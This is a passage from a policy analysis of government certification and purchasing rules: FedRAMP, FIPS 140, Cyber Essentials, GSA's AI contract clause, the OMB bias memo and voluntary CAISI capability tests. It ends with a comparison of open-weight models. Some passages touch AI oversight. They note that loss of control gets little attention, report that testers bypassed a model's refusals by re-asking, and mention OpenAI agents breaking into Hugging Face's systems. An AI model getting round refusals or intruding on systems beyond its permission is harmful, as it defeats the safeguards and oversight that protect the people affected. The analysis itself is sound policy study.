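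Location also affects whether certification spreads beyond government purchases. An architect who learns LEED for a city hall will probably work for private clients in the same region and can apply that knowledge at little extra cost. But a timber company can certify one forest for Belgium and sell uncertified logs from another to China. The British timber trade came closest to the Californian pattern because contractors in Britain worked for both public and private clients.

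## Security certification for software sold to governments

A standard could spread even more easily in software than LEED did in California, because a company can sell the same certified code to every customer at almost no extra cost per copy.

Because software is cheap to copy, the government can buy certified software without leaving less for private buyers, so the reshuffling that threatens timber rules cannot happen. Refusing uncertified software also frees up few copies for other buyers. Supply is very elastic because companies can make more or fewer copies at about the same cost. With a supply elasticity of 20 and a demand elasticity of −0.5, other buyers would take up only about 2 per cent of what the government refused, compared with a third when the supply elasticity was 1. Displacement in software has instead occurred when agencies used uncertified services and when companies built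 separate editions for the government.

### Three schemes

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists the security functions it claims for one version of its product, and pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product against those claims. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Around 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, at least for the less demanding evaluations, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat the evaluation for each government. The cost and duration depend on the product and the depth of the evaluation. A deeper evaluation doesn't necessarily mean a safer product, because the vendor may have claimed only a few functions.

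FIPS 140 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and generate keys. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect their information, and in 2002 Congress ended their power to waive such standards. An accredited laboratory tests the module's algorithms and then the module as a whole. NIST, the US standards institute, reviews the results with a Canadian partner agency and lists the version that passed. Repeating the process after a code change could take two years, according to *FedRAMP 20x makes cryptography compliance process easier*, a blog post from SafeLogic, which sells help with validation.

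The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services, meaning software and computing power that agencies use over the internet. The White House budget office, OMB, set it up in 2011 and told agencies to use it for all cloud services by June 2014, except private clouds that serve one organisation inside federal premises. Under the traditional procedure:

1. The provider finds an agency willing to sponsor it.
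2. It writes a security plan and hires an independent assessor, who tests the service and reports any weaknesses.
3. The provider sets out how and when it will fix them.
4. The sponsor reviews the evidence and decides whether to authorise the service for its own use.
5. The FedRAMP office reviews the documents and lists the service as authorised.

Other agencies can then reuse the documents, but each must make its own decision. In April 2023 there were 300 authorised services, and the 24 major federal agencies held 1,478 authorisations to use them, or almost five per service. These figures come from *Cloud Security* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

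Reuse saves money, but it also gives each agency a reason to wait for another to go first. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it had spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored from 2020 to 2022. According to an industry group, several agencies sponsored no services and relied on others' work.

### Agencies that went outside the scheme

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) reports that 15 of the 24 major agencies surveyed in 2018 said they also used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. One agency used 90 such services and the other 14 used a combined 157. The 24 agencies held 390 FedRAMP authorisations in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019, so these 247 cases were a substantial minority of the cloud services in use. Of the 47 cloud providers that replied to a separate survey, 31 said that agencies had used their services outside FedRAMP in fiscal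 year 2017.

Officials at two agencies told the auditors that no authorised provider met their particular needs. Another official said compliance was too expensive for providers, who wanted to see enough federal demand first. OMB also did little to check whether agencies followed the rules.

The count does not show how many of these services were insecure. One agency had issued its own authorisation because the provider was still going through FedRAMP. Another had private clouds that it considered exempt but still checked against FedRAMP's requirements. But the survey could not capture services that staff had adopted without their agency's knowledge, as some now do with AI tools.

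By early fiscal year 2023, only nine agencies reported unauthorised services to OMB, while 14 reported none and the Department of Defense reported separately. The apparent improvement may not be real, because Treasury and Veterans Affairs were not among the nine, yet both told GAO they had used unauthorised services. Their answers to OMB and GAO may cover different periods, but GAO also found that OMB had not ensured that agencies' reports were complete.

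Buyers of authorised services must still configure them properly and watch for new weaknesses. In its 2019 audit, GAO looked closely at four agencies and found that all four had left required information out of their plans for fixing known problems.

### Small suppliers and separate editions

Eight cloud providers gave GAO estimates of what they spent seeking authorisation between 2020 and 2022. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. They are not directly comparable, because one provider counted only the assessor's fee, about $367,000, while a small business that reported $3 million included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. But even $300,000 is a large fixed cost for a start-up with few government customers.

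Providers needed an agency sponsor as well as money. In FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), FedRAMP's security director, Nicole Thompson, says that many had trouble with this requirement because the first authorisation took so much of an agency's effort. A provider that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years, according to FedRAMP's review of its own record (2025). The programme had authorised only a little over 350 services in its first 13 years. Nobody has counted the firms that stayed out. GAO's cost figures don't cover these firms, because its auditors chose providers that had already sought authorisation.

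Large companies could also build a separate edition for the government. Nearly every service FedRAMP authorised in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused edition, whereas the earlier example of a supplier's decision suggested that software companies would usually upgrade everything instead. FedRAMP conceded in its review that its requirements had "effectively forced" companies to create government versions that were less effective and more expensive than the commercial ones. It had some reason to be harsh about the old system because it was promoting a replacement, but it was also admitting that its own rules had failed.

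The likely explanation is that certified software cost little to copy but was slow to change. Providers needed advance approval for significant changes, which the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said took four to 12 months. Keeping a separate edition for the government let a company avoid making its private customers wait too.

Separate government editions limit the spillover to private customers but do not rule it out. The editions often share much of their code, so if an assessor finds a flaw in the government edition, the company may fix both. But private customers do not benefit from protections that exist only in the government edition.

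### Certificates tied to one version

Approval delays are most dangerous when the change is a security fix. Suppose a laboratory has validated version 3.0 of a cryptographic module. A researcher finds a serious flaw in it, and the maker releases a fix the next day as version 3.0.1. The new version has no certificate, so an agency must either keep using the validated version with its known flaw or break the purchasing rule by installing the fix.

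Attackers may not leave much time for a second validation. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 software flaws matched with exploit code, in which the median time before an exploit appeared fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The analysis covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so most flaws are probably less urgent than this suggests. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company works on AI security tools, adds that a certificate can go out of date even if the product never changes, because AI tools can quickly find flaws that nobody knew about when the assessor tested it. The paper concerns the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a market-access law, but the same applies to a certificate that a government demands as a buyer.

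In January 2025, FedRAMP changed its approach with a policy on cryptographic modules that told providers to choose between two sources of software (FedRAMP, 2025). A "validated module stream" contains only versions that have passed validation, while an "update stream" contains the latest fixes, validated or not. FedRAMP generally prefers a patched module without a certificate to a certified one with a known flaw, but a provider may keep the flawed version if it has addressed the danger another way. Providers that use the update stream must submit each major new version for validation within six months of its release.

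At least one supplier of cryptographic software responded by offering an update stream for its validated modules, so that customers could install fixes as soon as they were available (Bouncy Castle, 2025). Installing fixes before they are validated carries a risk, because validation sometimes catches mistakes in new cryptographic code. FedRAMP therefore still strongly prefers algorithms that have passed NIST's tests, which suppliers can automate and rerun for each release.

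Under Common Criteria, a vendor that makes a minor change to a certified product can submit an analysis of its effect on security instead of repeating the whole evaluation, but a major change still requires a new evaluation. For cloud services, FedRAMP has started to let providers notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking permission.

It is unclear how much harm the old rules did. Coggill (2025), in *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance*, writes that they prevented organisations from applying critical security updates, but does not say how many were affected. He works for Canonical, which sells validated modules for its Ubuntu operating system. FedRAMP plainly considered the problem serious enough to change its policy, but neither it nor NIST has published how many systems ran flawed modules or how many of those systems attackers breached.

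### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a larger reform, FedRAMP 20x. Providers can now apply to FedRAMP directly, without a sponsor. They show that they satisfy a set of "key security indicators", often with automated tests that keep running after certification. This replaces the hundreds or thousands of pages they had to write about how they met a longer list of controls. Independent assessors still check the evidence.

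The first pilot covered low-risk services and had produced 13 authorisations by the end of September 2025. A second, for moderate-risk services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to a FedRAMP summary (2026). The scheme opened to all providers that summer under new rules, set out in FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Approvals are now called certifications and fall into four classes. FedRAMP will accept no new applications under the old procedure after 11 June 2027.

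The certificate counts below come from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, and the encryption rules come from FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026).

| Class | Nearest old level | 20x certificates, 3 November 2026 | Validated cryptographic modules, or updates of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 | Optional |
| B | Low | 12, all from pilots | Optional |
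| C | Moderate | 1 full, about 14 from pilots | Recommended |
| D | High | None | Required |

The only full Class C certificate went to the AI company Perplexity. It covers how well the company protects federal data, not how its AI behaves. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process.

FedRAMP was already working faster under the old procedure. In fiscal year 2025 it granted 131 authorisations, though it had planned 50, and cut its final review to under 30 days. The total number of authorised services reached 500 by mid-2026, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP hits 500 authorized cloud services*. But nearly 90 services were already waiting at the start of fiscal year 2025, so much of this growth came from clearing the queue rather than from firms the reform attracted.

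A wider choice of certified services should reduce agencies' need to go outside the scheme, but it is too early to tell whether it has. Most agencies had not reviewed a 20x application by May 2026. FedRAMP says agencies use the pilot services widely, but that it lacks the data to demonstrate this. Separate government editions also still exist, and one of the Class B certificates is for Google's Gemini for Government.

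Easier certification could also be weaker. Assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply to test, and FedRAMP acknowledged that they needed more guidance. Automated tests that run all year may well catch more problems than an assessor's single review of a large document, but FedRAMP has not published a comparison of security incidents under the two procedures.

### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials, launched in 2014, certifies a supplier's own computer systems, regardless of what the supplier sells. The firm must have five basic controls, such as keeping software up to date and limiting who can access accounts. An assessor checks the firm's answers to a questionnaire for the basic certificate, and also tests its systems for Cyber Essentials Plus. The government requires a certificate for certain contracts, including some that involve personal data.

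The official evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), concluded that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes. The UK government, however, prefers to cite a figure from insurers. In a speech it published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim, and that this proved the scheme worked.

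The figure doesn't prove that certification reduces claims, because it has the same selection problem as simple comparisons of certified and uncertified forests. Firms that already kept their software up to date can get the certificate most easily, and they would have made fewer claims anyway.

An earlier version of the figure was 80 per cent. It compared organisations with the same insurance policy, according to *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), a blog post by CyberSmart, which sells certification. This controls for what the policy covers but not for differences between the firms. Many certified firms get the insurance free with their certificate, while a firm that buys it may do so because it expects to be attacked. Claims also leave out most incidents, since 43 per cent of businesses in the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025)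 had identified a breach or attack, and few of these incidents can have led to a claim.

The experience of St James's Place, a wealth management company, is more relevant to a purchasing rule because the company requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of partner firms. Careless firms therefore cannot stay in the network without being certified. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, a review by the scheme's operator, quotes the company as reporting about 80 per cent fewer security incidents. The figure has no comparison group, and other security measures or changes in how partners report incidents could account for part of the fall.

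The scheme has spread little through the wider economy. In February 2024 just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1 per cent of the more than 5 million eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The count does not separate government suppliers from other organisations, so 1 per cent is an upper limit on spillover. Take-up may have grown since, as assessors issued 38,591 basic and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025. Adding those two figures would count firms with a Plus certificate twice, because they also need the basic one.

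### Total security

GAO's audits show that federal agencies used many services outside FedRAMP, and FedRAMP reports that its rules split products into government and commercial editions. There is no comparable evidence that certification reduces software breaches. Almost half of the 24 agencies told GAO in 2018 that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data, but this was their opinion rather than a count of incidents.

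Nobody has measured how security changed across certified and uncertified products combined. Researchers would need incident rates for government editions, commercial editions of the same products, and services that agencies used without authorisation.

Certifying a government edition can affect commercial editions because security engineers, unlike copies of software, are scarce. Suppose a company moves some of its best engineers to its government edition. Incidents there fall from 20 a year to 10, while incidents among its commercial customers rise from 100 to 104. The 4 added incidents offset 40 per cent of the 10 avoided, so leakage is 40 per cent, but the government's own records show only the improvement. If the engineers instead fixed code that both editions share and commercial incidents fell to 90, the government's records would omit that benefit too.

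## What governments require when they buy AI

The US government now attaches conditions to the AI it buys, but it does not require a safety certificate. Its purchasing rules mostly concern data, bias and foreign influence. It also tests some AI models for dangerous capabilities, but developers take part voluntarily, and neither of its two main AI purchasing rules makes a sale depend on the results.

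### The federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the federal government use to buy goods and services. On 28 September 2026 it issued a clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for purchases of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. The clause, which took effect on 19 October, is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment to follow. GSA planned to start adding the clause to its standing supplier contracts on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

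According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause binds a contractor only if the government is buying a system in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. A chatbot for agency staff meets both conditions. A consultancy that uses a chatbot only in its own back office is normally exempt, and so is a product in which the LLM plays a minor part. An agency could therefore reject a model for its own staff and still pay for a report that a consultancy wrote using that model.

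Contractors must keep government data separate from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends, and not train models on it without permission. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that they generally have to store and process it on agreed premises or in services authorised under FedRAMP, the federal cloud security scheme. FedRAMP authorisation is the closest the clause comes to requiring a certificate, and it covers how well the service protects data, not how the model behaves.

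The clause also has a flow-down provision, which requires contractors to impose some of the same duties on subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the LLM. The June draft had instead assigned duties by role, so every developer of a model in the supply chain had obligations. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with anyone in the chain and may not know that a federal supplier is using its model. The chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that approach.

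This makes the clause easier to comply with but less binding on developers. If a contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never sees government data and has no obligations to the contractor under the clause, although it knows the most about how the model behaves and which tests it has failed.

### Notices and government tests

Contractors must notify the government of certain changes and problems. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of the deadlines, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting weaker safeguards.

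| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| Planned material change, such as replacing the LLM | 30 days beforehand |
| The developer withdraws a model | 5 business days after the developer's own notice |
| A change materially weakens safety guardrails or truthfulness, or increases bias | 7 days |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor learns of it |
| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

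The seven-day notice is the requirement most relevant to safety. It gives the agency a chance to stop using a model if the developer weakens its guardrails, but it doesn't prevent the change. The notice works only if the contractor finds out about the change. A reseller relies on the developer to report it, and a developer that handles no government data has no duty under the clause to do so.

The government can also run its own automated tests at any time, for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It may suspend use of the model whenever it likes. The government can repeat these tests on the version its staff are using, whereas the software certificates went out of date as soon as the code changed. But the clause does not require the government to test, and it sets no pass mark. A pass would not count as certification under the ISO definition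 either, because the customer does the testing.

The March draft would have made the government's benchmarks and test data its own property, with no obligation to show them to the contractor. The June draft would have required the government to reveal them only if it cited bias as grounds for action against a contractor, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Secret tests are harder for developers to train their models to pass, but unlike a published certificate, they don't help other buyers, such as a hospital or bank, choose a model.

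### What survived from the March draft

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. After strong industry objections, it issued a second draft in June and then the September text.

| Subject | March draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI supplied to the government or used to perform the contract | LLMs that are a material feature of what the government buys |
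| Refusals | AI may not refuse requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies | GSA had removed this ban in June |
| Origin | American AI only, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the government's Unbiased AI Principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
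| Suppliers further up the chain | Contractor answers for all of them | Duties flow down to those that handle government data |
| Weaker guardrails | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days |
| Government testing | At any time | At any time |

The American-only rule would have excluded any system with a component that a foreign entity had made or controlled, even open-source code. GSA has some security reasons to care about origin, since a foreign government might be able to force a company to hand over data. But American models can be dangerous too, and knowing a model's origin does little to help GSA judge whether it could help someone build a weapon.

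The September text keeps a milder version of the concern. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms on to suppliers of fully open models, whose code, training data and parameters are all public. The exemption does not cover models with only their parameters made public. This distinction makes sense if the worry is hidden tampering, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model much more thoroughly.

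GSA tightened its terms on bias, then loosened them. In June it dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have had to ensure that their models followed the principles. By September it had removed most of this language. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles if asked, as Will (2026) notes in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

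### When a purchasing rule penalises safety restrictions

The ban on refusals in the March draft would have worked against safety certification. It would have barred an AI system supplied to the government from refusing to produce an output on the basis of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The draft would also have given the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the clause would have overridden any conflicting terms of service.

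Suppose a developer uses a filter to block every customer from generating working code for cyberattacks, and a federal security team asks for such code to test an agency's own network, which is lawful. Under the March draft, the filter would have put the contractor in breach. The developer could have removed the filter for everyone, built a separate government edition without it, or lost the business. A rival that never had a filter would not have faced this choice, so the rule would have shifted government orders towards developers with fewer restrictions. However, the draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its parameters, so refusals trained into the model could presumably have stayed.

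GSA gave no reason for the ban in the draft, but there is a serious case for it. Policies written for the general public may block lawful work by police officers and security analysts. A vendor could also change its policy mid-contract and leave an agency without a tool it depends on. One can also argue that in a democracy, legislators and courts should decide what the government may do, rather than a company's policy team.

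The case against it is that the law often lags behind what AI can do, so a use may be lawful only because no legislator has considered it yet. The developer may also know about dangers that the agency does not. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* adds the practical objection that a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance, even though it cannot negotiate the provider's standard terms. The article also links the ban to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" of its models, which ended with the government excluding Anthropic from its purchasing schedule.

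The draft's ban on refusals is compatible with its duty to report weaker guardrails if the government wanted safeguards under its own control. That might be safe where an agency has the expertise to set its own limits, but many agencies lack it, and some would have removed a vendor's restrictions without replacing them.

The June draft dropped both the ban and the "any lawful purpose" licence, and Will does not report either returning in the September changes. Vendors may still face some pressure. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor. A developer with the same worry might loosen its restrictions on hateful material, for example. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology,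 a civil liberties group that had criticised the earlier drafts, thought the final version left much less room for political misuse.

### The White House memo on unbiased AI

The White House budget office, OMB, set the policy on bias in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which carries out an executive order that President Trump had signed that July. It requires executive agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful when users ask for facts and that do not favour "ideological dogmas", with an exception for national security systems. The policy expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

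Agencies must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found;
- resources that help staff use the product properly;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for items such as the results of the vendor's own bias tests or the kinds of output its safety filters block. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem.

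No independent body has to check any of this, so it is not certification. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), Merve Hickok objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. They can choose tests that suit their models or tune the models to score well, and OMB sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. User complaints may go only to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. Hickok contrasts this with an earlier OMB memo on buying AI, which she describes as requiring independent evaluation. Her organisation had lobbied for such evaluation, but the conflict of interest is real. Vendors have an even more direct interest in the results than the Gujarat auditors, who tended to report what suited the factories that paid them.

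The best defence of OMB's approach is that an outside audit would be expensive and might not settle whether a model is ideologically neutral. FedRAMP's assessors check security against a detailed list of controls, but there is no agreed way to measure neutrality. An independent auditor would have to choose a definition, and vendors would dispute it. OMB also points out that agencies often buy through resellers, who may have little information about how the developer built the model.

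Hickok's other main complaint is that the memo largely exempts existing contracts. Agencies need only add the new terms to these contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. Her example is the AI company xAI, which signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for 42 cents per agency. If nobody amends it, that contract will run without the new terms for about 15 of the memo's 24 months.

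Agencies also don't have to apply the memo to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, though OMB tells them to do their own checks before using one. An official who finds the paperwork too slow could instead download one of these models, which would have no vendor to supply documents.

### State certification schemes

A 2026 executive order from California Governor Gavin Newsom directs state officials to develop vendor certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. Unless an independent party verifies these statements, the certifications would be only self-declarations. They would also leave out most of what a test for dangerous capabilities would cover.

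Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI, though neither became law that year. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Connecticut has a pilot similar to SB 813, in which private "independent verification organisations" check AI systems on the public's behalf.

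None of these three is a purchasing rule, but SB 813's approach could still create demand for certificates. Because certification would help protect developers from liability, they would have a reason to certify everything they sell, whereas a purchasing rule rewards certification only for products sold to the government. However, a lenient certifier could protect careless developers too.

### Voluntary tests for dangerous capabilities

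The federal government tests AI models for dangerous capabilities separately from its purchasing process. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. The tests focus on risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public disclosure of the tests and left out some leading companies.

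Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, added a second voluntary process. It directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models about 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

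Officials cannot use the order to create a licence or any other requirement for approval before release (GovCIO Media & Research, 2026). Its effect on purchasing is less clear. An agency that preferred suppliers who had submitted their models for testing would not be licensing anyone, since other suppliers could still sell to private customers. TechTarget (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether testing will remain voluntary in practice for companies bidding for federal contracts. If agencies began to expect testing, developers would face something close to a certification requirement without a published standard.

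GSA and CAISI have signed a memorandum of understanding on AI evaluation, which NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced on 18 March. CAISI is helping GSA develop ways to evaluate the models on USAi, a platform through which federal staff can use AI from several companies. They will test performance, security and how well the models function in everyday government work. GSA also promises guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The partnership could give agencies better evidence than vendors' own documents, and CAISI has the expertise to look for dangerous capabilities. But neither body mentions a certificate, a pass mark or tests for such capabilities on USAi in its announcement.

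Six AI companies made broader promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with the president on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to prevent them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. An outside auditor or evaluator is to check these controls and report to a committee of each company's board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. So each company can choose its own auditor and help decide what the auditor looks for.

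### Which rules cover the most serious dangers

| Measure | Who is bound | Who checks | Dangerous capabilities or loss of control | Safety certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Contractors selling LLMs through GSA | The buyer, if it chooses to | No set test; the government may test for "safety" | No |
| OMB memo | Federal agencies and, through contracts, LLM vendors | The buyer, from vendors' documents | No; covers truthfulness and political bias | No |
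| California's executive order | State officials and, once they adopt certifications, state vendors | The vendor attests | No; covers illegal content, bias and civil rights | Only if an independent body verifies the attestation |
| CAISI agreements | Developers that volunteer | CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Federal agencies | Cyber capabilities | No |
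| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An outside auditor each company works with | Both, in general terms | No common standard to certify against |

Loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop, gets the least attention. The accord's promise about unintended hacking comes closest to addressing it. GSA's clause has one relevant provision, which requires a system that works through several steps to give the agency a summary of the steps it records. An agency could use that summary to notice an AI agent opening files it had no reason to open, but only afterward, and only if the system had recorded that step.

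The tests for the worst dangers are therefore voluntary, and in some cases secret, while the binding rules mainly cover data, bias and origin. A developer can meet GSA and OMB requirements without showing that its model would refuse to help with a biological weapon. The government could fix this by accepting only models that had passed a named CAISI test. It would then need to publish at least the standard and the result, because neither developers nor private buyers can act on a test that only officials know about.

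## Which uncertified AI systems buyers can use instead

If a federal agency accepted only AI models that had passed a named CAISI test, its staff would still have the same work to do. They could use a certified model, find an uncertified one, or go back to doing it by hand.

Suppose an agency's staff use an uncertified chatbot for 1,000 tasks a week, and each task carries one unit of expected harm from problems such as errors and leaked data. The agency then requires a certified system with half the expected harm per task.

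| What happens to the work | Tasks | Harm per task | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to the certified system | 600 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Moves to an uncertified system that is just as safe | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Moves to a riskier uncertified system | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Staff do it by hand | 100 | none from AI | 0 |

The agency's records cover only the certified system, so harm appears to fall from 1,000 to 300 when it actually falls to 600. Displacement cancels 300 of the apparent reduction of 700, a leakage of 43 per cent. Two thirds of the leakage comes from the riskier system, which handles only a tenth of the tasks. To estimate the harm, we would therefore need to know which uncertified systems people use as well as how many people use them.

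Tasks that staff do by hand don't add to leakage, but the agency loses the time that AI saved, and people make mistakes too. Nobody can observe what share of tasks would move to uncertified systems until a government adopts such a rule, but we can compare how good those systems are and how easily staff can get them.

### Open-weight models run in-house

An agency can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers without signing a contract with the developer. The agency doesn't have to share its data, and it can adapt the model to its work. But the best open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private.

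In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the gap on its index of general capability had averaged four months since January. The gap was 8 index points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a separate estimate in July for cyber skills alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each had five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

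AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at cyber work.

Estimates from other dates and tests range from three to ten months. The Epoch AI figures come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research.

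| Source and date | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall performance | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
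| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

On AISI's tests, the gap in cyber skill between open and closed models narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap widened again. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made one of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat it. The next major open model, Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not repeated the jump. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the British and American institutes found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models.

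The general figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, which may explain part of the difference. If Epoch AI's index had the same bias, its four-month gap would be closer to eight months. But people who run private benchmarks often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

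Even an eight-month lag may not matter much for drafting letters or summarising reports. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can also do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's products successful. But a security team that needs the strongest available model is less likely to accept a substitute.

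Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agency that runs a model itself must also pay for hardware and maintenance staff, so a small office may find a subscription cheaper. But ordinary hardware can run capable models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched what had been the best available performance within a year.

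The greater danger is that anyone with an open model's parameters can remove its safeguards. Once the developer releases the model, it can never recall the copies, and it loses most of the control that a closed model's developer has to monitor use, block dangerous requests and ban customers. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

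How much it matters that safeguards can be removed depends on the user. A clerk who summarises letters has no reason to remove them, so for that work the substitute may be about as safe as a certified model. A criminal group has a strong reason to remove them, but government purchasing rules don't cover it. Open models can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

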